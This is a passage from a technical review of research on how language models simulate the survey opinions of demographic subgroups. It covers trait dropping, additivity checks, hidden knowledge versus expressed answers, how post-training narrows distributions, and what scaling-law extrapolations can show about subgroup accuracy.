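GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but it dropped traits just as often. A model can therefore become more accurate without getting better at combining traits.

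Single-trait errors also occur in simulations of people outside the United States. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a survey. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulation was right about which group favoured a position more in 49 and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

### Rare combinations and survey noise

After correction for sampling noise, simulations did slightly worse overall on common combinations of traits than on rare ones. The rare combinations include Republican atheists and Black Republicans, who are about a seventh as common as they would be if the two traits were unrelated. Before correction, the rarest combinations had the largest errors, but they also had the fewest survey respondents and therefore more sampling noise. For Republican atheists, GPT-4o-mini's error was 27.7 points, of which Rennard and Xypolopoulos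 attribute 9.9 to sampling noise. The remaining 17.8 points were below the average for common combinations.

The subtraction probably removes too much. When a model is far from the truth, survey noise moves the measured error up about as often as down, so it raises the average error by less than the size of the noise. Overcorrection is greatest in small cells, which could hide a real increase in error for rare combinations. A better check uses only cells with at least 100 respondents, where no correction is needed. In those cells, rarity had almost no relationship with error (a correlation of 0.04). This fits the figures from Shor and colleagues, in which the average error was no larger for Black Republicans than for all Republicans. But the check leaves out the rarest cells, so it can't rule out larger errors for them.

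*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) simulated voters and split racial groups by gender, age or education. Depending on the election, the error for the worst-simulated group was 0.05 to 0.14 before the split and 0.10 to 0.23 after it. Much of the increase came from the smaller size of the subgroups, several of which had fewer than 50 respondents. For race and gender, the increase in some elections was due to sampling noise, according to a test that shuffled respondents.

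Noise also affects comparisons of whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split each society's respondents in half and found that about a fifth of the variation between societies' average answers was sampling noise, so even a perfect simulation would correlate with the survey at only about 0.90.

### What additivity implies for identification

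In the earlier example, single-trait figures were consistent with any level of support among young rural people from 0 to 80%. Rennard and Xypolopoulos show that real American opinions usually fall close to the additive estimate within such a range. Accurate single-trait figures and the national figure are therefore enough to estimate opinion for most of the trait pairs in the study to within a few points. The models' much larger errors on these cells, such as GPT-4o-mini's average of nearly 24 points, come mainly from the models rather than from an identification failure.

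Much of the information needed to answer these questions was plausibly in the training data, because Santurkar and colleagues published the single-trait distributions with OpinionQA and Pew publishes its results. A model that remembered this information and added the differences would have done far better than any of the eight models.

Published tables may also explain why models drop traits. The tables usually cover one trait, so a model might repeat the table that fits best. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by dividing trait pairs into thirds according to how accurately GPT-4o-mini estimated the single traits. If the model were repeating tables, it should have dropped traits most often where those estimates were best. It dropped them at nearly the same rate in each third (78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%), so memorised tables are unlikely to be the main cause.

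The argument is limited because the accurate single-trait figures came from a survey, and additivity doesn't help anyone obtain them from what a group's members write. Additivity can remove the identification problem in combining traits, but it doesn't correct for selection in who writes or insincerity in what they write.

It is also an assumption about unobserved cells. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could check it only in cells where Pew had at least 20 respondents, and they ran the contest on people only in cells with at least 100. As with MRP, the assumption may fail where a cell is empty because its members refuse to answer surveys. The evidence covers combinations of at most three traits, so we can infer little from it about a profile with seven.

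Both the human and the model results come from closed questions that Pew asked Americans in English between 2017 and 2021. The waves share many respondents, so agreement between them is better evidence that the findings hold across topics than that they hold across different people. The prompts didn't state a year, so some of the models' error could reflect changes in opinion since the surveys. The shared respondents and the missing year matter less for the finding that models drop traits, because that finding depends on how a model's own answers change with the prompt. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend comparing simulation with MRP, which already uses the additive structure they found.

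### Checking whether subgroups add up

In a survey, the answers of subgroups always add up to the answers of the larger group. For women of different races r, for example,

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{women})=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{women})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{women},\,r)$$

Simulated answers can break this rule because each comes from a separate prompt, and a model that drops traits will often break it. In the earlier example without an interaction, support was 54% among young people, 46% among older people and 40% among rural people, half of whom were young. If a model uses only age when a prompt gives both traits, it gives 54% for young rural people and 46% for older rural people. These average 50%, but the same model gives 40% when the prompt mentions only rural people. Additive estimates of 44% and 36% would average 40%, matching the rural figure.

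*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) tested this consistency with GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. "Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt without reflection. The models answered two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, first with no description of the respondent and then with sex, race, education and religion added one at a time. The descriptions with all four traits covered 395 combinations.

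When the description gave at most three traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When it also gave religion, their most common answer, averaged over all combinations of traits, was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About 50% of the survey's respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second.

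This seems to conflict with Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who found that religion tends to lose its influence. Religion may dominate on abortion, where public debate links the two closely, and still lose influence on most other topics. Li and colleagues always added religion last, so their test can't separate its effect from the effect of having a fourth trait.

The answers on immigration were more consistent across levels because the three largest models gave nearly every subgroup the same answer with a probability above 95%. Subgroups that all give the same answer are automatically consistent with a larger group that gives it too. In the survey, only about 30% of subgroups agreed that strongly, and even this figure is probably too high, because the 395 cells averaged only 16 respondents each and a cell with one respondent is always unanimous. Inconsistency across levels is therefore a useful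 warning of error, even for cells nobody has surveyed, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite problem: their simulated distributions were more varied than the real ones. The difference probably comes from how the answers were elicited. Li and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to each answer, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked the model to divide 1,000 people among the options. They note that using probabilities gives narrower distributions.

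Li and colleagues explain the uniformity by arguing that models learn to make the most accurate guess. If 70% of a group favours a policy, always guessing "in favour" is right 70% of the time, while guessing "in favour" 70% of the time is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But next-token training rewards matching the real frequencies, so the explanation is more plausible for post-training, which all four models had undergone.

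### Interactions in how models rate people

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat people with combined identities, which is a different task from simulating those people's answers. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether "this person is the life of the party".

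The researchers fitted an additive regression to the ratings and measured how far each trait pair's average rating was from the regression's prediction. To test which differences could be due to chance, they kept each trait's own effect and randomly flipped the signs of the residuals. Across 13 open models, an average of 3.0% of the 738 pairs departed from additivity by more than chance could explain.

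Many earlier audits reported an intersectional effect whenever a combined group was further from the average than either trait alone would predict. By that standard, 7.1% of pairs qualified, but two effects in the same direction also qualify without any interaction. On artificial data with no interactions, the older standard flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the additive test. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a similar problem in their calibration, where a single trait came out ahead in 40% of comparisons even when the errors were additive.

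The strongest interactions in every model involved gender identity and sexual orientation. In a second test that changed only two labels in otherwise identical descriptions, 12 of the 13 models also showed an interaction between caste and class. The effects were small on any one scale. A typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from the separate effects of the two labels. Only about half of the flagged pairs were flagged again in a new sample of descriptions, and the test produced more false positives when ratings took only a few whole-number values, so single results need confirmation.

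Near-additive ratings are consistent with the finding that models drop traits. Every description in Rahul and colleagues' main set of 10,000 named all six traits. If a model ignored religion whenever a description also named caste, religion would have no effect on any rating, and an additive regression would fit perfectly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured each trait's effect in a prompt that named only that trait, so they could see the effect disappear when they added a second trait.

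## Experiments on what models know but do not express

A model that ignores race when simulating a person's answer may still have learned how race and opinion are correlated. If so, the error is an elicitation failure and isn't evidence for or against the claim that text contains this information.

### From an answer back to the training text

Write θ for a population's actual opinions, T for the training text, M for the trained model and A for its answers. The text depends on the population, the model on the text, and the answers on the model. Each step can lose information about the opinions but can't add any, which information theorists express as

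$$I(\theta;A)\ \le\ I(\theta;M)\ \le\ I(\theta;T)$$

where I(θ; A) measures how much the answers reveal about the opinions. So if a new prompt makes a model describe a cell accurately, and more accurately than a guess that ignores the cell, the training text must have carried information about that cell. It may still not have been enough to identify the cell's opinions, since text can make some values more likely without ruling out the others.

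Nothing follows from a bad answer, because an identification failure, estimation error or an elicitation failure could each have caused it.

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something (here, a group's survey answers) from the numbers inside a language model. Most probes are linear, meaning they add up those numbers with fixed weights, so they miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Probes also miss information in parts of the model that nobody examined. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information, let alone that the training text lacks it.

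Researchers fit a probe to real survey answers, which provide information about θ that doesn't come through the text, so the inequality no longer applies to the probe's output. They can credit a probe's success to the language model only if they show that the probe predicts better than a method that uses the same survey answers without the model.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

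In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to output A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. It answered A in all 200 calls. When told to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. The model could write out the requested probabilities almost perfectly, but the prompt had stated them, so this is little evidence of what it learned in training.

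Their test on 100 Pew questions is more informative. When GPT-4o answered separately as each of 100 described people, the total variation distance from the survey averaged 0.46. When it estimated the percentages for the whole population, the distance was 0.22. Describing actual Pew respondents instead of generated ones didn't improve the simulated answers. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question, although real people who share the six traits in the prompt often disagree.

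Raising the temperature can't fix this. A model gives each possible token a score, and the odds between two tokens are exp(d/t), where d is the difference in scores and t is the temperature. On some of the tasks with stated probabilities, d was about 14. That makes the odds more than a million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17.

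The Pew test covers only the whole population, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also tested six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes and Protestants. The study used 59 economic questions from a Pew survey and three pairs of base and post-trained models. In emulation, the model answered in its own words as a member of the group, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In estimation, the model stated the group's percentages directly. The table gives the total variation distance from the survey, averaged over the six groups and the whole population.

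| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Switching the post-trained 32B model from emulation to estimation cut its error from 0.427 to 0.185. Only part of this improvement is clear evidence of hidden knowledge. A guess that gives each of the four options an equal share has an error of 0.271, so 0.156 of the 0.242 improvement could come from spreading the answers out. The remaining 0.086 requires knowing which answers are more common. The post-trained 7B model's estimates were slightly worse than the equal-shares guess. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142, about half that of the equal-shares guess.

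*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) shows that a flat distribution can make a model's match with a population misleading. The study compared three models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match of the 66 to one model's stated percentages, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

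When the prompt did name a country, stated percentages again scored better than the probabilities of the answer letters. The two methods were about equally good at finding the country's most common answer, although their top answers differed on 37% of questions. The advantage of stated percentages therefore came mainly from how they spread responses across the options.

Asking models to describe the distribution of answers also worked better in the 20 broad cells that Gong and colleagues studied. In narrower cells, however, a description can be far off. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked models for a description, by having them divide 1,000 people among the options, and GPT-4o-mini's error for pairs of traits was still almost 24 points. Some of that error could be an elicitation failure that this kind of question doesn't fix.

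Some applications need an answer from each simulated person, so Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. It also made the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans more accurate. Their correlation with the real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share with the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. The new prompts did not reveal how either party answers, so the improvement came from information the model already had. This is a clear case of elicitation failure for group differences, but Democrats and Republicans are two of the most written-about groups in America.

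### How post-training narrows answers

Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs. Later training often has a different goal. If a developer rewards each answer separately, and answer j has probability p_j and earns reward r_j, the average reward is

$$\sum_j p_j\,r_j$$

Average reward is highest when the model always gives the best-rewarded answer. If opinion on a question splits 70/30, a model trained to maximize reward would stop expressing the minority view, even if it had learned the split correctly. Supervised tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, usually comes earlier and may have a similar effect if the examples show only one good answer to each prompt.

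Jang and colleagues tested how well OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, could sample from simple distributions. Its average error rose from 0.236 as a base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference training, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, largely on code, had a slightly lower error than the original base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version had a much higher one (0.540).

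The narrowing also appears in survey answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer six World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 70B | Spread relative to people | Answers that matched the person's |
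|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Supervised tuning halved the spread of the model's answers and barely improved accuracy. The base model's distributions were the closest to the human ones of any model in the study, although its individual answers were less accurate on average. Its wider spread alone is not evidence of more knowledge, because random answers also vary.

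Researchers have found conflicting effects of further tuning on how much models' survey answers vary. After tuning, the answers that Ziaei's most accurate model gave for Nigerians had 11% of the spread of real Nigerians' answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, found diversity within 10% of the human level after tuning on about 3,000 examples.

Narrowing also occurs outside surveys. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base versions, and that the gap was generally wider in larger models. *SimBench* found that base models simulated people's answers more accurately on questions where people disagreed, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed. The instruction-tuned models that most researchers use are therefore poorly suited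 to simulating a small, sharply divided subgroup.

Post-training also appears to distort some of what models learn from text about how groups differ. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as the real ones in the base models' answers and about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. The base models also ranked the 15 possible pairs of groups by how much they differ more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

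Using the base model is only a partial remedy, however. The base models' emulated answers were more accurate than the equal-shares guess, measured by total variation distance, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Grief-Albert and colleagues included no racial groups, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that two small base models neglected race even before post-training.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, but that models trained on records of human behaviour show the opposite pattern. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling and last at describing. A model that describes a distribution poorly may therefore still have learned it.

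### Reading group opinions inside a model

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Fathin Difa Robbani distinguishes three requirements for simulating a group: the model's internal states must contain information about the group, the arrangement of those states must reflect how groups really differ, and the model must use that information when it answers. Earlier work had shown that researchers can read group opinions from a model's internal states. Robbani tested the other two requirements, mainly in the base model Mistral-7B, on 169 subgroups, each defined by two traits and represented by at least 30 Pew respondents.

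For each cell, Robbani gave the model a short description, such as an Asian Hindu, and recorded its activity at 1,089 locations. Most of these were attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. At each location, Robbani measured how much the model's activity differed between every two cells of the same kind, and correlated this with how much their Pew answers differed. A correlation near 1 would mean that the more two cells differ in their opinions, the more the model's activity differs between them.

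With enough locations, some will match the survey by luck. Robbani therefore chose the best location using some of the prompts or cells and scored it on the others. The middle column of the table gives the resulting correlations.

| Traits that define the cells | Match between internal and real differences | Improvement from naming the right group |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.017 |
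| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.019 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.002 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.003 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.018 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.003 |

Part of the match comes from the wording of the labels, since neighbouring income bands have similar labels and the people in them have similar opinions. At one head that worked for all six kinds of cell, correcting for this lowered the correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.35. For most other kinds the correlation stayed well above chance, but the evidence for race and religion became inconclusive. Three versions of a second model family gave similar maps, which were also weakest for race and religion.

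The last column concerns use, which Robbani measured as how much closer the model's answers came to a group's real answers when the prompt named that group instead of another. In the main test, replacing the whole identity improved the answers by about 0.004, or roughly 1% of their total error of about 0.37. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the figure was 3.9%. On one question, the real answers of 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for them differed by only 1.7.

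These figures measure how far the answers move towards the right group. Robbani describes them simply as how far the answers move, but the answers could have moved further in irrelevant directions. The figures also come from the probabilities of answer letters, so a model writing in its own words might use the identity more.

Robbani tested for a causal link by copying internal activity from a run that named one group into a run that named another. Copying all 32 heads of the eleventh layer had a clear effect only for race and ideology, where it produced 42% of the change from replacing the whole identity. The cells that the model arranged most faithfully showed no effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A faithful arrangement therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answers depend on it. But the experiment used only 12 pairs of groups per kind of cell,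 so it could have missed moderate effects. It also changed one layer at a time, so other layers may have supplied the same information.

Robbani also fitted a linear probe to the activity of a single head, leaving out one cell at a time and predicting its answers. The predictions were 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but averaging the other cells' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model, 0.211 for a probe and 0.133 for the average. Because the average uses no information about the left-out cell, the probe's improvement over the model does not by itself show a large elicitation failure.

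The probes also barely predicted which cells agree more with a given statement. Their correlation with the real order was at most 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers and a possible maximum above 0.8. The probes' gains could have come from the survey answers used to fit them, so they aren't good evidence that the model has hidden knowledge about particular cells.

The arrangement of the cells is better evidence, because Robbani didn't fit it to survey answers, apart from choosing the location. It suggests that text taught the model which cells tend to resemble each other across many questions. In principle, a researcher could use that to improve estimates for one cell with data from similar cells, but it doesn't give the share of any cell that holds a view. Robbani tried pooling neighbouring cells, using a less accurate version of the map, but the attempt failed.

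### Which facts about a person change the answer

Labels matter much more in some other experiments. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku took 1,281 clear differences between groups in a Pew survey and counted how many the simulated answers reproduced. The typical model reproduced 22.6% when given only eight of a respondent's earlier answers, 41.8% when also given the respondent's own demographic profile, and 11.6% when given a stranger's profile instead.

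The stranger's profile still affected the answers. When the researchers sorted the same answers by the profile in the prompt, 36% of the differences appeared. For example, real people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to hold investments outside a retirement account. Simulated people differed by 51 points when sorted by the incomes in their prompts, but by only 2 points when sorted by their actual incomes.

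Models did much worse with other labels, especially on attitudes. With the person's own profile, the typical model reproduced 76% of differences in people's circumstances but only 22% of differences in their attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of eleven models put atheists ahead. In a second survey, on national identity, almost half of the ethnic differences that models clearly showed were in the wrong direction.

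In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found that personal facts can also influence models' answers too much. They described 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey by country, nine facts about their lives and 21 statements about their values, then asked two models to answer 15 questions as each person. These facts accounted for 19% of the variation in people's real answers. The variation they produced in the models' answers was equal to 62% of the total variation in real answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

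The models' answers also depended less on country and more on personal values than people's answers did. Country accounted for 32% of what the facts could predict about people's answers, but only 14% for Gemini's and 9% for GPT-5-mini's. Personal values accounted for 37% for people, 53% for Gemini and 70% for GPT-5-mini. On responsibility for climate change, GPT-5-mini relied mainly on how much the person cared about nature, while country was the best predictor of real answers. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential fact, the fact ranked next became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

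The models' answers often leaned in the right direction. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with a statistical model's predictions for someone with the same profile, and GPT-5-mini's had a correlation of 0.55. Their correlations with the actual person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. The share of people giving each answer could still be far off. For example, 20.1% of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again produced only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people.

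Models overuse personal facts in Europe and underuse them in America, possibly because they rely on a fact when its wording suggests an answer. Caring about nature suggests feeling responsible for the climate, and a high income suggests owning investments. Being Catholic doesn't obviously suggest a view on retirement income, so a model would have to learn the connection from what Catholics say. If this is right, simulation will be least reliable for cells whose opinions a stranger couldn't guess from their labels.

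A regression given the same information about each person as the models reproduced 77% of the attitude differences in the Pew survey, while the typical model reproduced 22%. Wang, Shan and Ku had fitted the regression to other respondents' answers to the same questions, so its success shows that demographic facts and earlier answers can predict these attitudes once a survey has asked about them. It doesn't show whether the training text lacked this connection or the models failed to learn or use it.

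## Scaling studies

If a larger model trained on the same text makes smaller errors, gaps in the text can't have caused the part of the error that disappeared. Researchers can therefore train models of increasing size on one body of text and measure how quickly their errors shrink. A scaling law is a formula that relates error to model size, training data or computing power. Ziems and colleagues fitted such laws to simulated survey answers from people who share seven traits, so their results are the most relevant to small subgroups.

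### Eighty-five models and one corpus

The 85 models have between 0.2 billion and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They all have the same design and were trained on the same collection of web text, DCLM. Training each one took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. For each computing budget, Ziems and colleagues looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text, and they fitted their scaling laws only to the models with that balance.

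Each cell in the World Values Survey data combines country, sex, generation, education, social class, how important people consider religion, and urban or rural residence. A typical prompt describes a rural Bangladeshi woman born between 1981 and 1996, with primary education, who considers herself working class and calls religion very important. The model then predicts how people in that cell answer a question such as how important family is to them.

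The error measure, or loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's distribution p and the model's distribution q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss is zero if the model's distribution matches the group's, and it grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to a common answer. If a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts 80% support has a loss of about 0.22, and one that predicts 89% has a loss of about 0.47.

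Compute explained 85% of the variation in loss on the World Values Survey, 97% in a set of psychology experiments where models predicted people's choices, and 88% in a long-running American study where they predicted people's later answers from earlier ones. On the World Values Survey, loss fell as compute increased in all 17 countries and territories tested. Gaps in the training text can't fully explain the smaller models' errors on these groups, because larger models trained on the same text did better.

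The groups tested are defined by seven traits, but they are the most common combinations in each country, because each group needed at least 30 responses per question. The answer options in the prompt allow 3,840 combinations of the six traits other than country, though some describe nobody. A national sample of 1,200 people can contain at most 40 groups of 30.

The 30-response minimum also means that even a perfect simulator would not reach zero divergence. When n people answer a question with k options, the expected divergence between their answers and the true distribution is about (k − 1)/(2n). For 30 people, this is 0.05 with four options and 0.15 with ten.

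### Results by country, not by cell

The cells combine seven traits, but Ziems and colleagues report results only by country. Their results therefore can't show whether predictions improved more slowly for rural cells than for urban ones, or whether less educated people's answers became easier to predict at all.

A country's average loss can hide subgroups that don't improve. If 40 equally weighted subgroups start with a loss of 0.50, and 38 of them fall to 0.20 while the other two don't change, the average falls to 0.215, which could be mistaken for improvement in every subgroup. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues more generally that the single measure behind a scaling law may not reflect how well a model works for every group of people, and that larger populations contain more such groups.

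### Why general ability helps some countries more

Controlled experiments at the scale of commercial models would cost too much, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 base models released by other developers, with up to 70 billion parameters. To analyze these models together, they placed them on a common scale of ability, following the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024). The scale was a single measure that captured 62% of the variation in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

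This score explained 60% of the variation in loss for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. With 35 models, the last two relationships could easily have arisen by chance. A developer who makes a model better at standard tests can therefore expect it to simulate Canadians better, but there is little evidence that it will simulate Pakistanis better.

To see whether training text could explain the difference, Ziems and colleagues counted how often the names of ten large cities per country appeared in a billion tokens of DCLM. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. General ability predicted the loss better for countries whose cities appeared more often, and the correlation between the fit and the logarithm of the count was 0.7. The paper lists counts for only eight countries. If the correlation was calculated from those eight,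 its 95% interval is from about zero to 0.94.

Counts of city names are also a poor guide to how many of a place's inhabitants wrote any of the text, because outsiders write about the place too. Libyan cities appeared 3,862 times, slightly more often than Pakistani ones, though Pakistan has about thirty times as many people. Foreign news about Libya's civil wars may account for many of the Libyan mentions.

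### Myanmar and the factor of 83

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the loss for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. The lowest loss for Myanmar among the 35 released models was 0.48, and the slope of Myanmar's scaling law was −0.25. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.25, eliminating it takes 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 such increases, and 10^1.92 is 83.

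The arithmetic is correct, but a straight line can't describe a loss that never goes below zero. Elsewhere the paper gives its law in a different form:

$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha$$

where L is the loss and C the compute. This is a power law, under which a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.25, or 0.56. The two readings of the slope lead to very different forecasts:

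| Compute, relative to today's best model | Loss on a straight line | Loss under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The loss never reaches zero under the power law. Reducing it to 0.05, the score of a perfect simulator on a four-option question in a cell of 30 people, would take about 8,500 times as much compute.

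The calculation also combines a starting point from one set of models with a slope from another. Yi 1.5 34B, one of the released models, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, over 7,000 times the largest budget in the controlled experiment. Over that range, the straight line predicts that the loss will fall by almost 1. Yi's loss on Myanmar was at least 0.48, so the line could hold only if the largest controlled models had a loss of about 1.45 or more. That is worse than giving four options equal shares, which never produces a loss above 1.39. The power law would require an even higher starting loss, above 4.

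Either the gains slow down long before a model reaches Yi's size, or the released models learned less about Myanmar from each unit of compute because their developers used different text. In either case, the slope from the small models poorly predicts how larger ones will perform.

Ziems and colleagues ask readers to treat their extrapolations as rough magnitudes. They note that one of them, William Held, predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from models with a 300th of its compute. However, a scaling law can extrapolate well for one kind of loss and badly for another. *Predictable Scale* (2025) warns that findings from small experiments often fail to carry over to full-sized models, which often take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. It proposes a refined law that it claims extrapolates reliably. *Position* (2025), which argues for more work on smaller models,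 describes "broken" scaling laws that allow sudden changes in the trend.

The forecast for Myanmar is also in tension with the paper's conclusion that simulations of underrepresented populations will improve more slowly. In the controlled experiment, compute explained 90% of the variation in Myanmar's loss, more than it did for the survey as a whole. Across the released models, general ability explained only 8%.

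The two results are compatible if the choice of training text matters. The controlled models were all trained on the same mix of web pages, so a larger compute budget meant more text about Myanmar as well as everything else. Some developers of the released models added synthetic text, and extra text on mathematics or programming can also raise test scores without teaching a model anything about Myanmar. The factor of 83 therefore assumes that developers will keep using the same mix of web pages as they increase compute, which they may not do.

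### Why a falling curve can't rule out a floor

Scaling laws for language models usually include a constant. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives the standard form as

$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+aN^{-\alpha}+bD^{-\beta}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large they become. Any difference in opinion between a group's writers and its other members would be part of L∞.

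Recall the two populations that produce the same text, one with 70% support for a policy and the other with 34%. Suppose a small model begins with a crude stereotype and puts support at 95%, and larger models move towards the 70% in the text. Because the text is the same, the models and their answers are the same in both cases:

| The model's estimate | Loss if real support is 70% | Loss if real support is 34% |
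|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 70% (unlimited compute) | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The loss falls at every step in both populations. In the second population, it falls by four-fifths, but the final estimate is still 36 points too high. A falling loss curve shows that some estimation error is shrinking, but it does not rule out an identification failure.

A floor in the loss is very hard to detect from the shape of the curve over the range researchers can afford to test. Suppose the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.48 while compute rises a hundredfold. These two values fit both a law in which the loss falls towards zero and one in which it falls towards 0.10. On a yes-or-no question, a loss of 0.10 would remain if the text put support at 70% and the true figure were about 48%.

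| Compute | Law that ends at 0 | Law that ends at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the tested range | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 times the start | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| 100 times (end of the tested range) | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 10,000 times | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| 1 million times | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| 100 million times | 0.246 | 0.267 |

Halfway through the tested range, the two laws' predictions differ by less than 0.001. If compute explained 85% of the variation, as it did for the World Values Survey, individual results would typically lie about 0.015 from the curve, nearly twenty times the difference between the laws. Even at 10,000 times the compute of the largest model tested, the predictions would differ by only 0.012.

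Adding compute is therefore an expensive way to find a floor. A survey could cost less if it drew a random sample of a cell and asked people what they think and whether they write about such subjects online. Researchers could then score the same models against the members who write and against the whole cell. If the loss fell towards zero for the writers but levelled off for the whole cell, the floor would come from selection. Researchers could also train two models with equal compute, include interviews with people who don't normally write in the training text of only one, and check whether that model's loss for the cell falls below the old curve.

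A curve could also level off because of sampling noise, a change in opinion since people wrote the text, or an elicitation failure, so leveling off doesn't prove an identification failure.

### Wider comparisons

*SimBench* tests whether size helps on a broader range of questions. It gave 45 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, questions about moral dilemmas and economic choices as well as opinions. Its score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a guess U that gives every option an equal share:

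$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

where P is the human distribution and Q the model's. A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than equal shares scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current ones can do.

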